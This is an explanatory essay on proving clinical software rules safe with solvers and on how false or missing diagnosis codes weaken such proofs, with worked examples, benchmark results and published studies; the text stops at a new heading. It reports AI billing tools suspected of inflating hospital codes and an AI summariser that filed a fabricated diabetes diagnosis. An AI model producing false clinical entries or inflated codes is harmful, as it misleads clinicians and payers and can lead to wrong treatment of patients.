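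The Reuters report by Niasse (2026), *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, gives the figure as covering 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's own page, which places the added spending between 2023 and 2025. The two are consistent if 2023 is the baseline, so the sum is for two years, not three.

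The share of hospital stays billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. About $653 million of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying categories. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports more than 55,000 of these extra complex cases, or about $11,800 each.

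An increase of three percentage points is unremarkable on its own. Norway's share of complicated stays, though defined differently, rose 16 points in seven years without AI.

Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, and those of excess acid in the body by 33%. At the hospitals where coding had grown fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, but intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. Dafny used evidence about treatment in the same way to study the 1988 price change.

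This evidence makes it unlikely that sicker patients explain the whole increase, but it doesn't show that the new diagnoses are false. Anaemia, one of the association's main examples, varies widely in severity. Physicians usually transfuse stable patients only when their haemoglobin is far below the level at which anaemia begins, so a correct diagnosis of mild anaemia needn't lead to a transfusion. The association says on its page that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values", which makes them well suited to detection by AI.

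Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* had made a similar argument about childbirth. It estimated that a rise in diagnoses of anaemia after acute blood loss had added $22 million to the cost of maternity admissions in a year. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* explains that the analysts saw a mismatch between coding and care when a patient had the code but had not received a transfusion. By that standard, the mild anaemia in the newsletter would count as a mismatch even though the patient had it.

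Neither analysis isolates AI as the cause. Insurance claims don't show whether a person or a program proposed a code, and hospitals may have hired more coders or trained their physicians in the same years. DHInsights, a digital-health publication, called the evidence in the childbirth study suggestive but "not definitive". To separate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know when each hospital began using each tool and compare its coding with that of similar hospitals that had not yet started.

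Both sides have money at stake. Blue Cross insurers pay these bills and gain if regulators or employers come to distrust hospital coding. The American Hospital Association replied that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess how the tools affect quality, access or spending. A month earlier, its *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) had called insurers' claims about AI and coding unsubstantiated and accused insurers of using upcoding as a pretext for paying less. It attributes the growth in complex coding partly to older and sicker patients. Companies that sell the tools say the tools correct years of under-documentation, as LaPointe reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

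The vendors' explanation is plausible for some conditions. Sepsis codes used to miss many patients, so a rise in them could be a correction. A study by Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts and Harvard researchers found more intensive coding of septicaemia admissions, as well as of office and emergency visits. But according to TechTarget's *Medical coding, GLP-1s push BCBSMA spending up 12%*, the researchers didn't estimate how much this added to spending, and couldn't rule out that providers were simply documenting more.

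Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that there might be "an element of correct coding" in the increase. But she asked why similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge, and thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026). Her view seems reasonable for the fastest-growing hospitals, though the published figures can't show how much of the increase each explanation accounts for.

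Coding software can change a safety rule's effects even if every new code is correct. Suppose a hospital requires a specialist's review before anyone with a recent D62 code (anaemia from acute blood loss) receives a blood thinner. As long as physicians record D62 mainly after serious bleeding, the rule delays treatment for few people. If software starts proposing D62 after every low blood count, the rule will also delay treatment for patients who lost little blood and may need protection from clots. The proof of the rule would still hold, because neither the rule nor the official meaning of D62 has changed.

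### A false diabetes entry in London

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) traced the error to a summary in his medical record marked as "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by Anima Health, helps general practices process incoming documents by suggesting summaries and codes.

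The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary didn't mention it. The summary described chest pain and breathlessness, attributed them to probable angina from coronary artery disease, and listed a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes along with drugs and doses. It listed its source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". These details look like placeholder text, but Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions about the case.

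Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, said a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and begun to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. He called it a "one-off case of human error" and said a person must review every document before it is filed. Another health service employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both explanations can be true, since the software made the false entry and the reviewer failed to stop it. British regulators had registered Annie in the lowest-risk class of medical device, which relies on a clinician reviewing the output before anyone acts on it.

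England's eye screening programme invites people with diabetes from the age of 12. A simplified version of its rule would send an invitation if the record lists diabetes and the patient is at least 12. A verifier could prove that a program follows this rule for every possible record. Nolan presumes, but has not confirmed, that the false summary led to the man's invitation. If so, the rule worked correctly, and he was invited because his record met both conditions.

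The harm was small because the rule led only to an invitation and the man knew enough to object. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day, and they found the summary together. The health service employee pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice such an error. A rule that started heart medication based on the same summary could have done more harm.

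Some ways of making coded data more reliable might have failed here. The summary supplied both a diagnosis and matching drugs, so a program that required both would have treated the diabetes as confirmed if it took its drug list from the summary. Pharmacy dispensing records would have provided a more independent check. So would requiring a raised haemoglobin A1c, because a laboratory instrument produces that number, not the software that wrote the summary.

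## What a proof over coded inputs establishes

An SMT solver can prove that a program follows a rule for every possible record without testing each one. The solver is itself a program, which takes a set of logical and arithmetic constraints and determines whether any input can satisfy them all. To prove that software never does something dangerous, an engineer has the solver search for an input that would make the software do it. If no such input exists, the software is safe in that respect.

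### Checking three rules with a solver

Suppose a clinic's software suggests naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, to some patients with joint pain. Naproxen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take anticoagulants (blood thinners). The software reads four yes/no facts from the record: codes for knee arthritis (M17.9), gout (M10.9) and long-term anticoagulant use (Z79.01), and an entry saying that the patient can't tolerate colchicine, another gout drug. It has three rules in order of priority and follows the first one that applies.

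| Priority | If the record shows | The software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | Gout and intolerance of colchicine | suggests naproxen |
| 2 | Use of anticoagulants | does not suggest naproxen |
| 3 | Arthritis of the knee | suggests naproxen |

Rule 2 is a safety guard. Somebody later added rule 1 above it for gout patients with few other options, and didn't think about bleeding.

The safety property is that the software never suggests naproxen when the record contains Z79.01. To check it, an engineer encodes the rules as a formula. *K* stands for knee arthritis, *G* for gout, *A* for anticoagulants, *C* for colchicine intolerance and *N* for a suggestion of naproxen. *N* is true exactly when (*G* and *C*) or (*K* and not *A*). The engineer then adds the negation of the safety property, "*A* and *N*", and checks whether it and the formula can both be true.

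The solver returns "satisfiable" and an example in which *G*, *C* and *A* are all true. This counterexample is a patient with gout who takes an anticoagulant and can't tolerate colchicine. The engineer can run the software on this record and see it suggest naproxen.

The simplest repair is to move the guard to the top. Now *N* is true exactly when *A* is false and either *K* or (*G* and *C*) is true. Adding "*A* and *N*" requires *A* to be both true and false, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This result proves that the repaired rules satisfy the property for all 16 possible records.

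Anyone could check 16 records by hand. Forty yes/no inputs allow more than a trillion, but a solver doesn't have to try each one, because when a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, it rules out every record that shares those values. It can also handle numbers, such as a filtration rate below 30.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint that applies this method to clinical rules with the solver Z3, includes an example of the same kind of fault, in which a higher-priority rule re-enables an unsafe drug for a patient on an anticoagulant. The proof applies to the rule layer, a finite set of explicit rules that limits what a clinical AI system may do, but not to a language model working behind those rules. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has such a fault, but a solver can always decide this for finite rules over a finite set of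 inputs, given enough time. Free text can't enter the rule layer until a person or another program has turned it into one of the allowed values.

### Unknown values and repeated visits

Some safety properties compare two patients. One in the preprint concerns triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. It requires that marking a critical value as unknown never lowers the urgency that the rules assign. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is missing shouldn't be rated less urgent than the same patient with a dangerously low reading. To check this, the verifier gives the solver two copies of the rules with the same inputs, except that one value in the second copy is "unknown". The solver then searches for a case in which the second patient gets a lower urgency.

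This property helps with incomplete data only if the software can distinguish "unknown" from "no". An empty field for a blood test means "unknown", but the absence of N18.4 from a list of diagnoses can mean either. A designer could treat every missing code as unknown, but the rules would have to treat nearly everyone as possibly having kidney failure.

Other properties concern a series of visits. Suppose a patient says she can't afford food, and the software opens a task that should stay open until somebody helps her. A faulty rule might close it after several unrelated visits. To look for such faults, the verifier makes one copy of the rules for each visit, and each copy starts from the state where the previous one ended. The solver then searches for a sequence of events that closes the task before anyone has helped her.

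This covers only a fixed number of visits. To cover any number, the verifier tries to prove that if the property has held for several steps in a row, it must also hold at the next. If that attempt runs out of time, the verifier should report "unknown". During testing, the researchers found that their verifier had briefly reported such a timeout as proof of safety. They fixed the fault, but a proof still depends on the software that produces it.

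### How the solver compared with other methods

The preprint's test set, CIV-Bench, contains 832 invented sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property. In 612 of them, some input or sequence of events violates the property, and in the other 220 none does. Eight of the nine groups cover medical and social care, including drug safety, triage and the follow-up of mental health problems, and the ninth contains deliberately hard computations. The researchers established the right answers without a solver, using a program that tried every input or explored every state the rules could reach.

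| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| GPT-5.5, a frontier language model | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 30.2 s |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 s |

Random testing, which the preprint uses to represent current practice, missed 43 violations. It found every violation that required four or fewer conditions or visits to coincide, but only 35.7% of those that required twelve, because random records rarely contain such specific combinations. If a violation appears only for one combination of twelve yes/no inputs, one random record in 4,096 will have that combination on average, and a test of 1,000 random records will miss it about 78% of the time. Of the 43 missed violations, 27 were in realistic rules about care over several visits.

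Three physicians also examined 30 of the items, 20 of which contained violations. By majority vote, they identified 16 of those 20 and raised one false alarm. They caught every fault that needed up to three conditions to coincide, but only one of the four that needed six. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa = 0.22). Tracing priorities through a list of rules isn't a clinical skill, so these results are weak evidence about their medical judgement. They suggest, however, that a committee of doctors reading a hospital's rules will miss some interactions between the rules.

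The researchers had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the language model, GPT-5.5, but they report that it didn't. They argue that the two provide different kinds of evidence. When GPT-5.5 classifies a rule set as safe, the only reason to believe it is its good record on other rule sets, whereas the solver's answer covers every input. GPT-5.5 also had an easier task than a safety filter in a real product, because it received a clean statement of each rule set rather than a conversation. The preprint didn't test such filters.

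The solver's perfect score mainly shows that the researchers encoded the rules properly, because a correct solver with a correct encoding can't give a wrong answer on finite rules. A program could establish the right answers by trying every input, so exhaustive testing would have given the same guarantee for the rule sets that cover a single visit. A solver becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to try. According to the preprint, real rule layers are larger, and verifying them takes more computation as they grow.

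CIV-Bench used no patient data, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. The researchers work for Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to people on Medicaid. One of them, a physician, wrote the safety properties. The team has released the test set and code, so others can repeat the comparison. Nobody has yet shown the same result on a live clinical system.

### Published guidelines as rules

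Attempts to turn medical guidelines into a form computers can follow are much older. In *From Guardrails to Compilers*, Zheng, Chua and colleagues list several formal languages for this purpose, including GLIF, PROforma and Asbru. In the early 2000s, the European project Protocure translated guidelines, including one on jaundice in newborns, into Asbru and checked their properties with a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct formal proofs. The work exposed ambiguities and gaps in the original texts.

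The 2026 preprint encoded parts of three published American guidelines. For each, the researchers made a faithful version and a version with a plausible copying error. The solver proved the faithful versions safe and returned a patient as a counterexample to each version with an error.

| Guideline | Safety property | Error introduced | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish infants aged 8 to 60 days who look well | No infant aged 21 days or younger, or with a high-risk test result, goes home | The rule omits the neutrophil count, a measure of white blood cells | A 22-day-old with a high count goes home |
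| Severe high blood pressure in pregnancy | Every patient with sustained pressure of at least 160 systolic or 110 diastolic gets urgent treatment | "And" replaces "or" | A patient with only one reading in the severe range gets no treatment |
| Stroke caused by a blocked artery | No patient with pressure at or above 185/110, or with bleeding in the skull, gets the clot-dissolving drug alteplase | The rule omits the diastolic limit | A patient with too high a diastolic pressure gets alteplase |

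These mistakes are believable, and any of them could hurt somebody. The guidelines are small, though. The infant rules have 1,696 possible inputs (53 ages in days times 32 combinations of five yes/no findings). The same people derived the rules and the safety property from the same guideline text, so if they had misread it the same way both times, the proof would still have succeeded. Most of the inputs are ages and measurements, not diagnosis codes.

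### Three conditions on the proof

A proof of this kind establishes that the encoded rules satisfy the stated property for every input. It protects a patient only if the specification is right, the encoding is faithful to the software the clinic runs, and the inputs are true. The repaired naproxen rules could fail on any of these. The specification covers naproxen but not ibuprofen, which is also dangerous with an anticoagulant. The pharmacy might give naproxen a new internal number that the guard doesn't recognise. Or the patient might have started an anticoagulant at another hospital, so nobody has entered Z79.01.

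The preprint states that it proves neither the clinical correctness of the specification nor the faithfulness of the encoding to a deployed system. It then calls specification error the remaining risk, which is too narrow when the inputs are coded. A false code is still a valid input to the rules, so a clinic with an ideal specification could give naproxen to a patient who should not take it.

### Specifying harm

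Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at hospitals in Singapore, take seriously the objection that guidelines aren't code. Guidelines contain ambiguities, exceptions and passages that call for expert judgement, and encoding all of these as rigid rules would make them seem more precise than they are. Zheng and colleagues would therefore encode only the parts that come close to fixed rules, such as not giving cetuximab to patients with colorectal cancer and an activating KRAS mutation. Where a guideline leaves room for judgement, a physician could override it by signing and giving a reason. They would also run each encoded guideline on past patients and count how often it wrongly refused or wrongly allowed a treatment. This would test the specification itself against real cases, but they haven't built the system they propose.

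Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, raises a broader objection in *What is Harm?* (2025), arguing that no specification of harm can be complete if harm is defined outside the specification. The main example is medicine, where physicians have tried to avoid harm for millennia and still have no full definition of it. Amputating a leg is an injury or a successful treatment depending on the patient, and a full definition would have to classify every such case correctly.

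Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, puts the argument in terms of information theory. Let *O* be whether an action is actually harmful, and *S* the specification's classification of it. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures how uncertain *O* is without the specification, and the mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that *I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*) whenever harm is ambiguous or depends on context, no matter how good the learning algorithm is or how much data it has.

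By definition, *I*(*O*; *S*) equals *H*(*O*) minus the uncertainty that remains once *S* is known, so the inequality only means that some uncertainty always remains. That doesn't follow from *O* being uncertain at the start. For example, whether a patient's filtration rate is below 30 is uncertain before the test, but a rule that uses the true rate leaves no uncertainty. The result depends on the premise that harm is external to the specification in a way that no rule can capture, and the support for that premise comes from examples like medicine, not from the mathematics.

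Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic. In an appendix on harm, they suggest a definition that a verifier could check against a world model. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) presents a similar definition as an answer to all the objections raised so far, including the question of whether failing to act can cause harm. But somebody has to choose the default. For a patient in pain, it might be life without treatment or life with the best available drug, and the same prescription can count as harmful under one default but not the other.

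Formal definitions of harm in medicine also conflict. One counts a patient as harmed if they do worse on the treatment they got than they would have done on the alternative. Another depends on whether the physician met the standard of care. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that a physician can choose an accepted treatment and the patient can still do worse than they would have on another, which is harm under the first definition but not the second.

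*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) raises a further problem with comparing treatments by how many patients would have done better on the alternative: the ranking can be circular. Suppose a third of patients do best on drug A, then B, then C. Another third do best on B, then C, then A, and the rest do best on C, then A, then B. Switching everyone from A to C leaves one third worse off and two thirds better off, as does switching from C to B or from B to A. Each switch looks like an improvement, but after all three everyone is back on drug A.

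Young is therefore probably right that nobody can now write a complete specification of medical harm. A rule layer doesn't need one, because a rule like "never suggest naproxen with Z79.01" forbids one combination without defining harm. But software that never suggested any drug would also satisfy this rule. Some CIV-Bench properties address this by requiring an action, such as a set of tests for certain symptoms. A list of such properties covers the harms its writers thought of.

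### An alert that stopped when a code changed

Hospitals have used rule layers for decades under the name clinical decision support, which includes alerts about drugs, allergies and overdue tests. Adam Wright's group, which also ran the trial of problem-list prompts, has studied how these rules fail. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at a Boston hospital for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. The alert suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested recently.

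In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients weren't due for an alert until they had taken it for a year. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly, and nobody noticed until February 2013, when Wright tried to demonstrate the alert and it didn't appear. The researchers estimate that about 9,774 alerts were missing by then, though one patient could account for several.

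A proof about code 40 would have stayed valid after the change, like the proof about the deleted code Z68.1, but it would not have prevented this. To prevent it, the safety property would have needed to refer to amiodarone through the hospital's current drug list, so that changing the list also changed the property.

A solver could have caught another fault at the same hospital. Somebody, apparently by accident, added conditions about sex and smoking to an alert for lead tests in two-year-olds, without specifying which values should match. The software treated these empty conditions as false, so the alert stopped for 850 days. If an engineer had asked a solver whether any record could trigger the alert, it could have returned "unsatisfiable", but only if the encoding also treated empty conditions as false, which the rule itself didn't specify.

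Wright, Ai and colleagues later collected 68 cases from 14 American sites and sorted them by cause in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. Their categories fit the three conditions roughly as follows.

| Condition that failed | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Right specification | The design was wrong, for example because it omitted a type of drug | 11 |
| Faithful encoding | Staff built a sound design incorrectly | 14 |
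| Faithful encoding | Codes, values or units changed and the rule did not | 16 |
| Faithful encoding | Software defects, faulty transfers to the live system and similar problems | 23 |
| True inputs | An outside service failed | 4 |

The boundaries between causes are not sharp, and since staff volunteered many of the cases, the numbers don't show how common each cause is. Still, in most of the failures the design was reasonable but the software that ran didn't match it. A solver could help with the 14 building errors. In one, an analyst typed the wrong minimum age for a chlamydia test, for example 10 instead of 16. A solver comparing the rule with the design would have returned a 10-year-old girl as a counterexample.

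In 31 of the 68 cases, the rule had worked at first and failed later, so a proof at launch would not have helped. One hospital laboratory renamed its thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3", and an alert calling for the test began to appear for patients who had just had it. At another site, a flu vaccination alert depended on one person switching it on each autumn, and in two years that person was on leave. Rerunning a solver after every change to the rules or code lists would take only a few thousandths of a second per rule set, but it would not detect an alert that nobody had switched on.

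Missing alerts are especially hard to notice, because users complain about alerts that appear wrongly but seldom about ones that fail to appear. Malfunctions are also widespread. Of the 29 chief medical information officers who answered the 2016 survey, 27 had seen at least one at their hospital, although the sample wasn't representative. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) still describes similar patterns of malfunction across organisations.

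### Inputs that the rules cannot check

In one of the Boston cases, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes failed after a restart and reported that no drug belonged to the class that includes aspirin. An alert then prompted physicians to start aspirin or a similar drug for heart patients who were already taking one. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751. The rule was correct and ran as designed, but its input was false for every drug in the class.

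The four cases with this kind of cause are weak evidence that false inputs are rare, because Wright and colleagues counted a malfunction only when a rule failed to work as designed or expected. An alert that responds correctly to a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record is working as designed. The eye-screening invitation to the London man without diabetes would probably not have counted as a malfunction, and neither would a metformin order for a patient whose kidney disease nobody had coded.

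Staff noticed the aspirin fault quickly because it affected many patients at once. A missing Z79.01 code affects one patient, and the rules process that record as they should.

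## What a guarantee about the record implies for the patient

A hospital can't tell from a record whether the patient is missing a code she should have, but it can estimate how many patients are. From that estimate, it can work out how often a proven rule will let a harmful drug through.

### From the record to the patient

Let *s* be the patient's actual state, *r* the record, and π(*r*) the action the program takes after reading the record. A solver's proof establishes safe(*r*, π(*r*)) for every possible *r*, which means the action is acceptable if the record is true. The patient needs safe(*s*, π(*r*)), an action that is acceptable for her actual condition.

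Suppose safety depends only on the variables that the rule reads, such as whether the patient has kidney disease. If *r* and *s* agree on those variables, safe(*s*, π(*r*)) must have the same value as safe(*r*, π(*r*)), which the proof has shown to be true. A violation can therefore happen only when *r* and *s* disagree on at least one of the variables, so

P(violation) ≤ P(*r* and *s* differ on a variable that the rule reads).

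This bound holds whatever causes the errors and whichever patients they affect, but it depends on the assumption about safety. If a drug also harms people with stomach ulcers and the rule doesn't read ulcer codes, the bound doesn't cover that harm. The bound also weakens as a rule reads more variables. If a rule reads ten variables and each is wrong for 5% of patients, up to half of all patients could have an error in at least one.

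### A rule about painkillers

Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen can reduce blood flow through the kidneys and damage kidneys that are already weak. A rule layer might block them whenever the record contains a code for chronic kidney disease. In an illustrative clinic with 10,000 patients, 10% have the disease, and the code has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. An AI system proposes one of these painkillers for 20% of patients, regardless of whether they have the disease or the code.

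| | Has kidney disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carries a code | 600 | 180 | 780 |
| Carries no code | 400 | 8,820 | 9,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 600 out of 780, or 77%. The record is wrong about kidney disease for 580 patients (400 missed and 180 falsely coded), so the bound is 5.8%. The expected number of violations is lower because a false code only makes the rule block a painkiller that would have been safe, and the system proposes the painkiller for only a fifth of the 400 missed patients. Those 80 people have kidney disease and receive the painkiller even though the proof of the rule is valid.

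Without the rule, 200 people with the disease would have received the drug. The rule prevents 60% of these violations, equal to the code's sensitivity. It also unnecessarily blocks the drug for 36 patients who have the code but not the disease.

The figure of 80 assumes that the system proposes the drug equally often to patients with and without a code. If the system proposes it more often to older people with joint pain, and their kidney disease often goes uncoded, the number will be higher, though it can't exceed 400.

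### With measured error rates

Fleet, Dixon and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting chronic kidney disease in population-based administrative databases*, measured the accuracy of kidney codes for 123,499 people over 65 in Ontario. Because all of them had taken a blood test, the researchers could compare the codes with filtration rates instead of charts. A patient counted as coded if any of 11 kidney-disease codes appeared in five years of hospital records and physicians' claims. Sensitivity was 32.7% and specificity 96.9% for a filtration rate below 45, and 58.8% and 94.6% for a rate below 30.

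| Per 10,000 patients | Illustrative clinic | Ontario, rate below 45 | Ontario, rate below 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Have the disease | 1,000 | 1,540 | 426 |
| Have it but carry no code | 400 | 1,036 | 176 |
| Carry a code without having it | 180 | 262 | 517 |
| Bound on violations | 5.8% | 13.0% | 6.9% |
| Expected violations | 80 | 207 | 35 |

The last row still assumes that the system proposes the drug for 20% of patients, which is realistic for Ontario, where 21.4% of the patients had a prescription for such a painkiller in the previous six months. In the last column, many of the 517 "falsely" coded patients probably have milder kidney disease, so refusing them the drug may be right. The choice of codes also matters, since the hospital code N18 alone would have identified only 12.2% of the patients with a rate below 45.

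Results from elsewhere vary widely. *Quantifying Time to Diagnosis of CKD in the United States* cites a review of 19 studies in which the sensitivity of kidney-disease codes ranged from 3% to 88%, with a median of 41%. *A retrospective multi-site examination of chronic kidney disease using longitudinal laboratory results* (Fung, Haghamad and colleagues, 2024) compared laboratory results with codes at three American health systems. In the three systems, 78%, 32% and 66% of patients with laboratory evidence of stage 3 or 4 disease had no code for it. The systems extracted their data separately, which may explain part of the difference.

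In the Japanese clinics covered by *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD*, 98.4% of people who met the criteria for kidney disease had no code for it 90 days later. If the illustrative clinic missed the same share, its rule would prevent about three of the 200 violations.

### Asking for a blood test

The clinic could treat a missing code as "unknown" and require a blood test before giving the painkiller. This applies the idea behind CIV-Bench's triage property, that missing information should never make a patient look safer. About 1,844 of the 9,220 patients without a code (20%) would need a test. The tests would find the 80 patients whom the rule misses, or one for about every 23 tests.

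Many patients would already have a recent result, since Fleet and colleagues note that most older people in Ontario have at least one outpatient test of this kind in a given year. If 80% of the 1,844 had a usable result on file, the clinic would need only about 370 new tests. The other burdens would be a delay for those patients and the staff time to follow up abnormal results.

The rule would then depend on a filtration rate, which software estimates from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic kidney disease*, describe a study of 1.2 million people in Stockholm in which a newer formula moved 36.2% of patients with stage 3 to 5 disease into a different stage. So the proof would still rely on a model of the patient, though researchers can test this model more directly than a physician's decision to record a diagnosis.

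### Checking a second source

An easier way to find missing diagnoses is to search test results the hospital already has. *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease* recommends looking for patients who have no kidney code but have two filtration rates below 60 at least 90 days apart. *The computerized algorithm for renal assessment improves diagnostic accuracy of renal impairment* tested such a program on 1,551 hospital patients. The program identified 976 of the 1,031 who had chronic kidney disease and produced no false positives. None of the 55 patients it missed had earlier results in the database.

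Those figures make the program look better than it is, because the researchers defined the disease using the same kind of filtration records that the program read. They show that software can apply the definition reliably when the results exist, but the results are often missing, even for patients at high risk. At the three health systems that Fung and colleagues studied, 59%, 83% and 77% of patients with diabetes had gone the year without the recommended kidney tests, which include a urine test.

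Dalrymple and colleagues note that if each of two redundant components fails at most once in *n* times, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in *n*² times. Suppose the codes miss 40% of patients with kidney disease and the stored results also miss 40%. If the misses are independent, both sources miss only 16% of these patients, and expected violations fall from 80 to 32. But someone who rarely sees a doctor is likely to have neither a code nor a test. In the worst case, both sources miss the same 400 people and expected violations stay at 80.

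### Coding as a noisy sensor

Engineers working on camera-based systems can include such errors in the proof itself. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. To get round the perception gap, the researchers replaced the camera and the network in their model with a table of errors.

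The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the plane's true position, and counted how often it output each position. The angle, for example, had three possible values. When the true value was 0, the network output 0 in 67.5% of images, 1 in 30.4% and 2 in 2.1%. They combined these probabilities with simple models of the plane and its controller. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the plane ever leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

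The same method works for codes if the "sensor" is the whole chain of people and software between the patient and the code. In the illustrative clinic's table, a patient with kidney disease has no code with probability 0.40, and a patient without it has a code with probability 0.02. The probability of a violation is then 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.8%. If the specification allows at most 1% of patients to receive a painkiller that their kidneys can't tolerate, a verifier can prove that the clinic meets it. With the Ontario rates for a filtration rate below 45, the probability is 2.1%, so the proof fails.

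Unlike the solver's proof, this guarantee is about patients, but it allows about 80 of them to receive the wrong drug. It also depends on estimated probabilities, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals as well as single values. If the clinic had estimated its sensitivity from 200 patients with the disease, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 67%. Expected violations would lie between 66 and 94, so the clinic would still meet the 1% limit.

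Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that their test images are a representative sample of it. They call relaxing these assumptions a challenging task for future research. Both assumptions are harder to defend for codes, because payment affects what hospitals record.

### Allowing for any coder

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often have to include people, and they doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically, which means listing a set of possible behaviours for each person without saying how likely each one is. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

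For coders, the set could contain every sensitivity between 50% and 70%. The verifier would have to assume the worst value, 50%, which gives 100 violations and just meets the 1% limit. The clinic would not need to know why its coders miss diagnoses, or whether they miss more on Fridays, as long as their sensitivity stays within the range.

The range of sensitivities is hard to choose. If it covers all the findings of the 19 studies, down to a sensitivity of 3%, the worst case is 194 violations. If it includes the possibility that coders never record kidney disease, the worst case is 200, the same as having no rule. A wide range is more likely to include the truth, but a verifier that uses it will reject every program that treats a missing code as evidence of healthy kidneys. Rejecting them could still be useful, because it would force the designer to add the blood test.

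### Errors that cluster

In the aircraft model, the network makes a new estimate from each image, so an error on one image may not recur on the next. The researchers also add a check that rejects doubtful images, and the system then takes another picture. Rereading a health record, by contrast, gives the same answer, because a code that is missing today will usually still be missing next month.

The pattern of missing codes affects who is harmed. Suppose the system proposes the painkiller to each patient with kidney disease at five separate visits. If the kidney disease code were missing at random in 40% of visits, these patients would receive the drug twice on average, and about 92% of them would receive it at least once. If the code were permanently missing for 40% of the patients, those patients would receive the drug all five times and the others never would. The expected number of violations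 is the same, but repeated doses in the same people are probably worse for their kidneys.

Errors also cluster by age and sex. In Ontario, kidney codes had a sensitivity of 43.7% for men and 25.7% for women. *Estimated GFR reporting is not sufficient to allow detection*, a study of an Italian hospital, found 28.4% for men and 12% for women, without an obvious explanation. One possible reason is that women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, so a physician who looks at creatinine instead of the filtration rate may think a woman's result is normal.

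A system that proposes the drug for 20% of patients would cause about 260 violations per 10,000 women and 150 per 10,000 men, as calculated from the figures that Fleet and colleagues report. A hospital that promised a rate of no more than 2.1% would meet that limit overall but exceed it for women. The difference by age is larger. Among patients aged 66 to 80 with no kidney code, 6.7% had a filtration rate below 45, compared with 23.2% of those over 80.

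One solution is to use several error tables. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for vision, with a separate table for each environmental condition. A hospital could build tables by sex, age and clinic, and require the guarantee to hold for each group. The hospital would need enough patients with known kidney function in every group, and would still miss groups that nobody thought to separate. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), the researchers derive a guarantee from sample data, then check it against data from the setting where the system will operate. A hospital could likewise test another hospital's guarantee on its own laboratory results before relying on it.

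The missed patients may also be more vulnerable than those with codes. Stewart and colleagues cite a national audit in England and Wales in which patients with uncoded kidney disease had up to 500% higher mortality than coded patients of similar age, sex, disease stage and general health. Missing codes can't explain the whole difference, since doctors may not bother to code kidney disease in someone with advanced cancer or dementia. But the audit suggests that the 80 people who receive the painkiller could be frailer than the 120 whom the rule protects.

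### When the rule changes the codes

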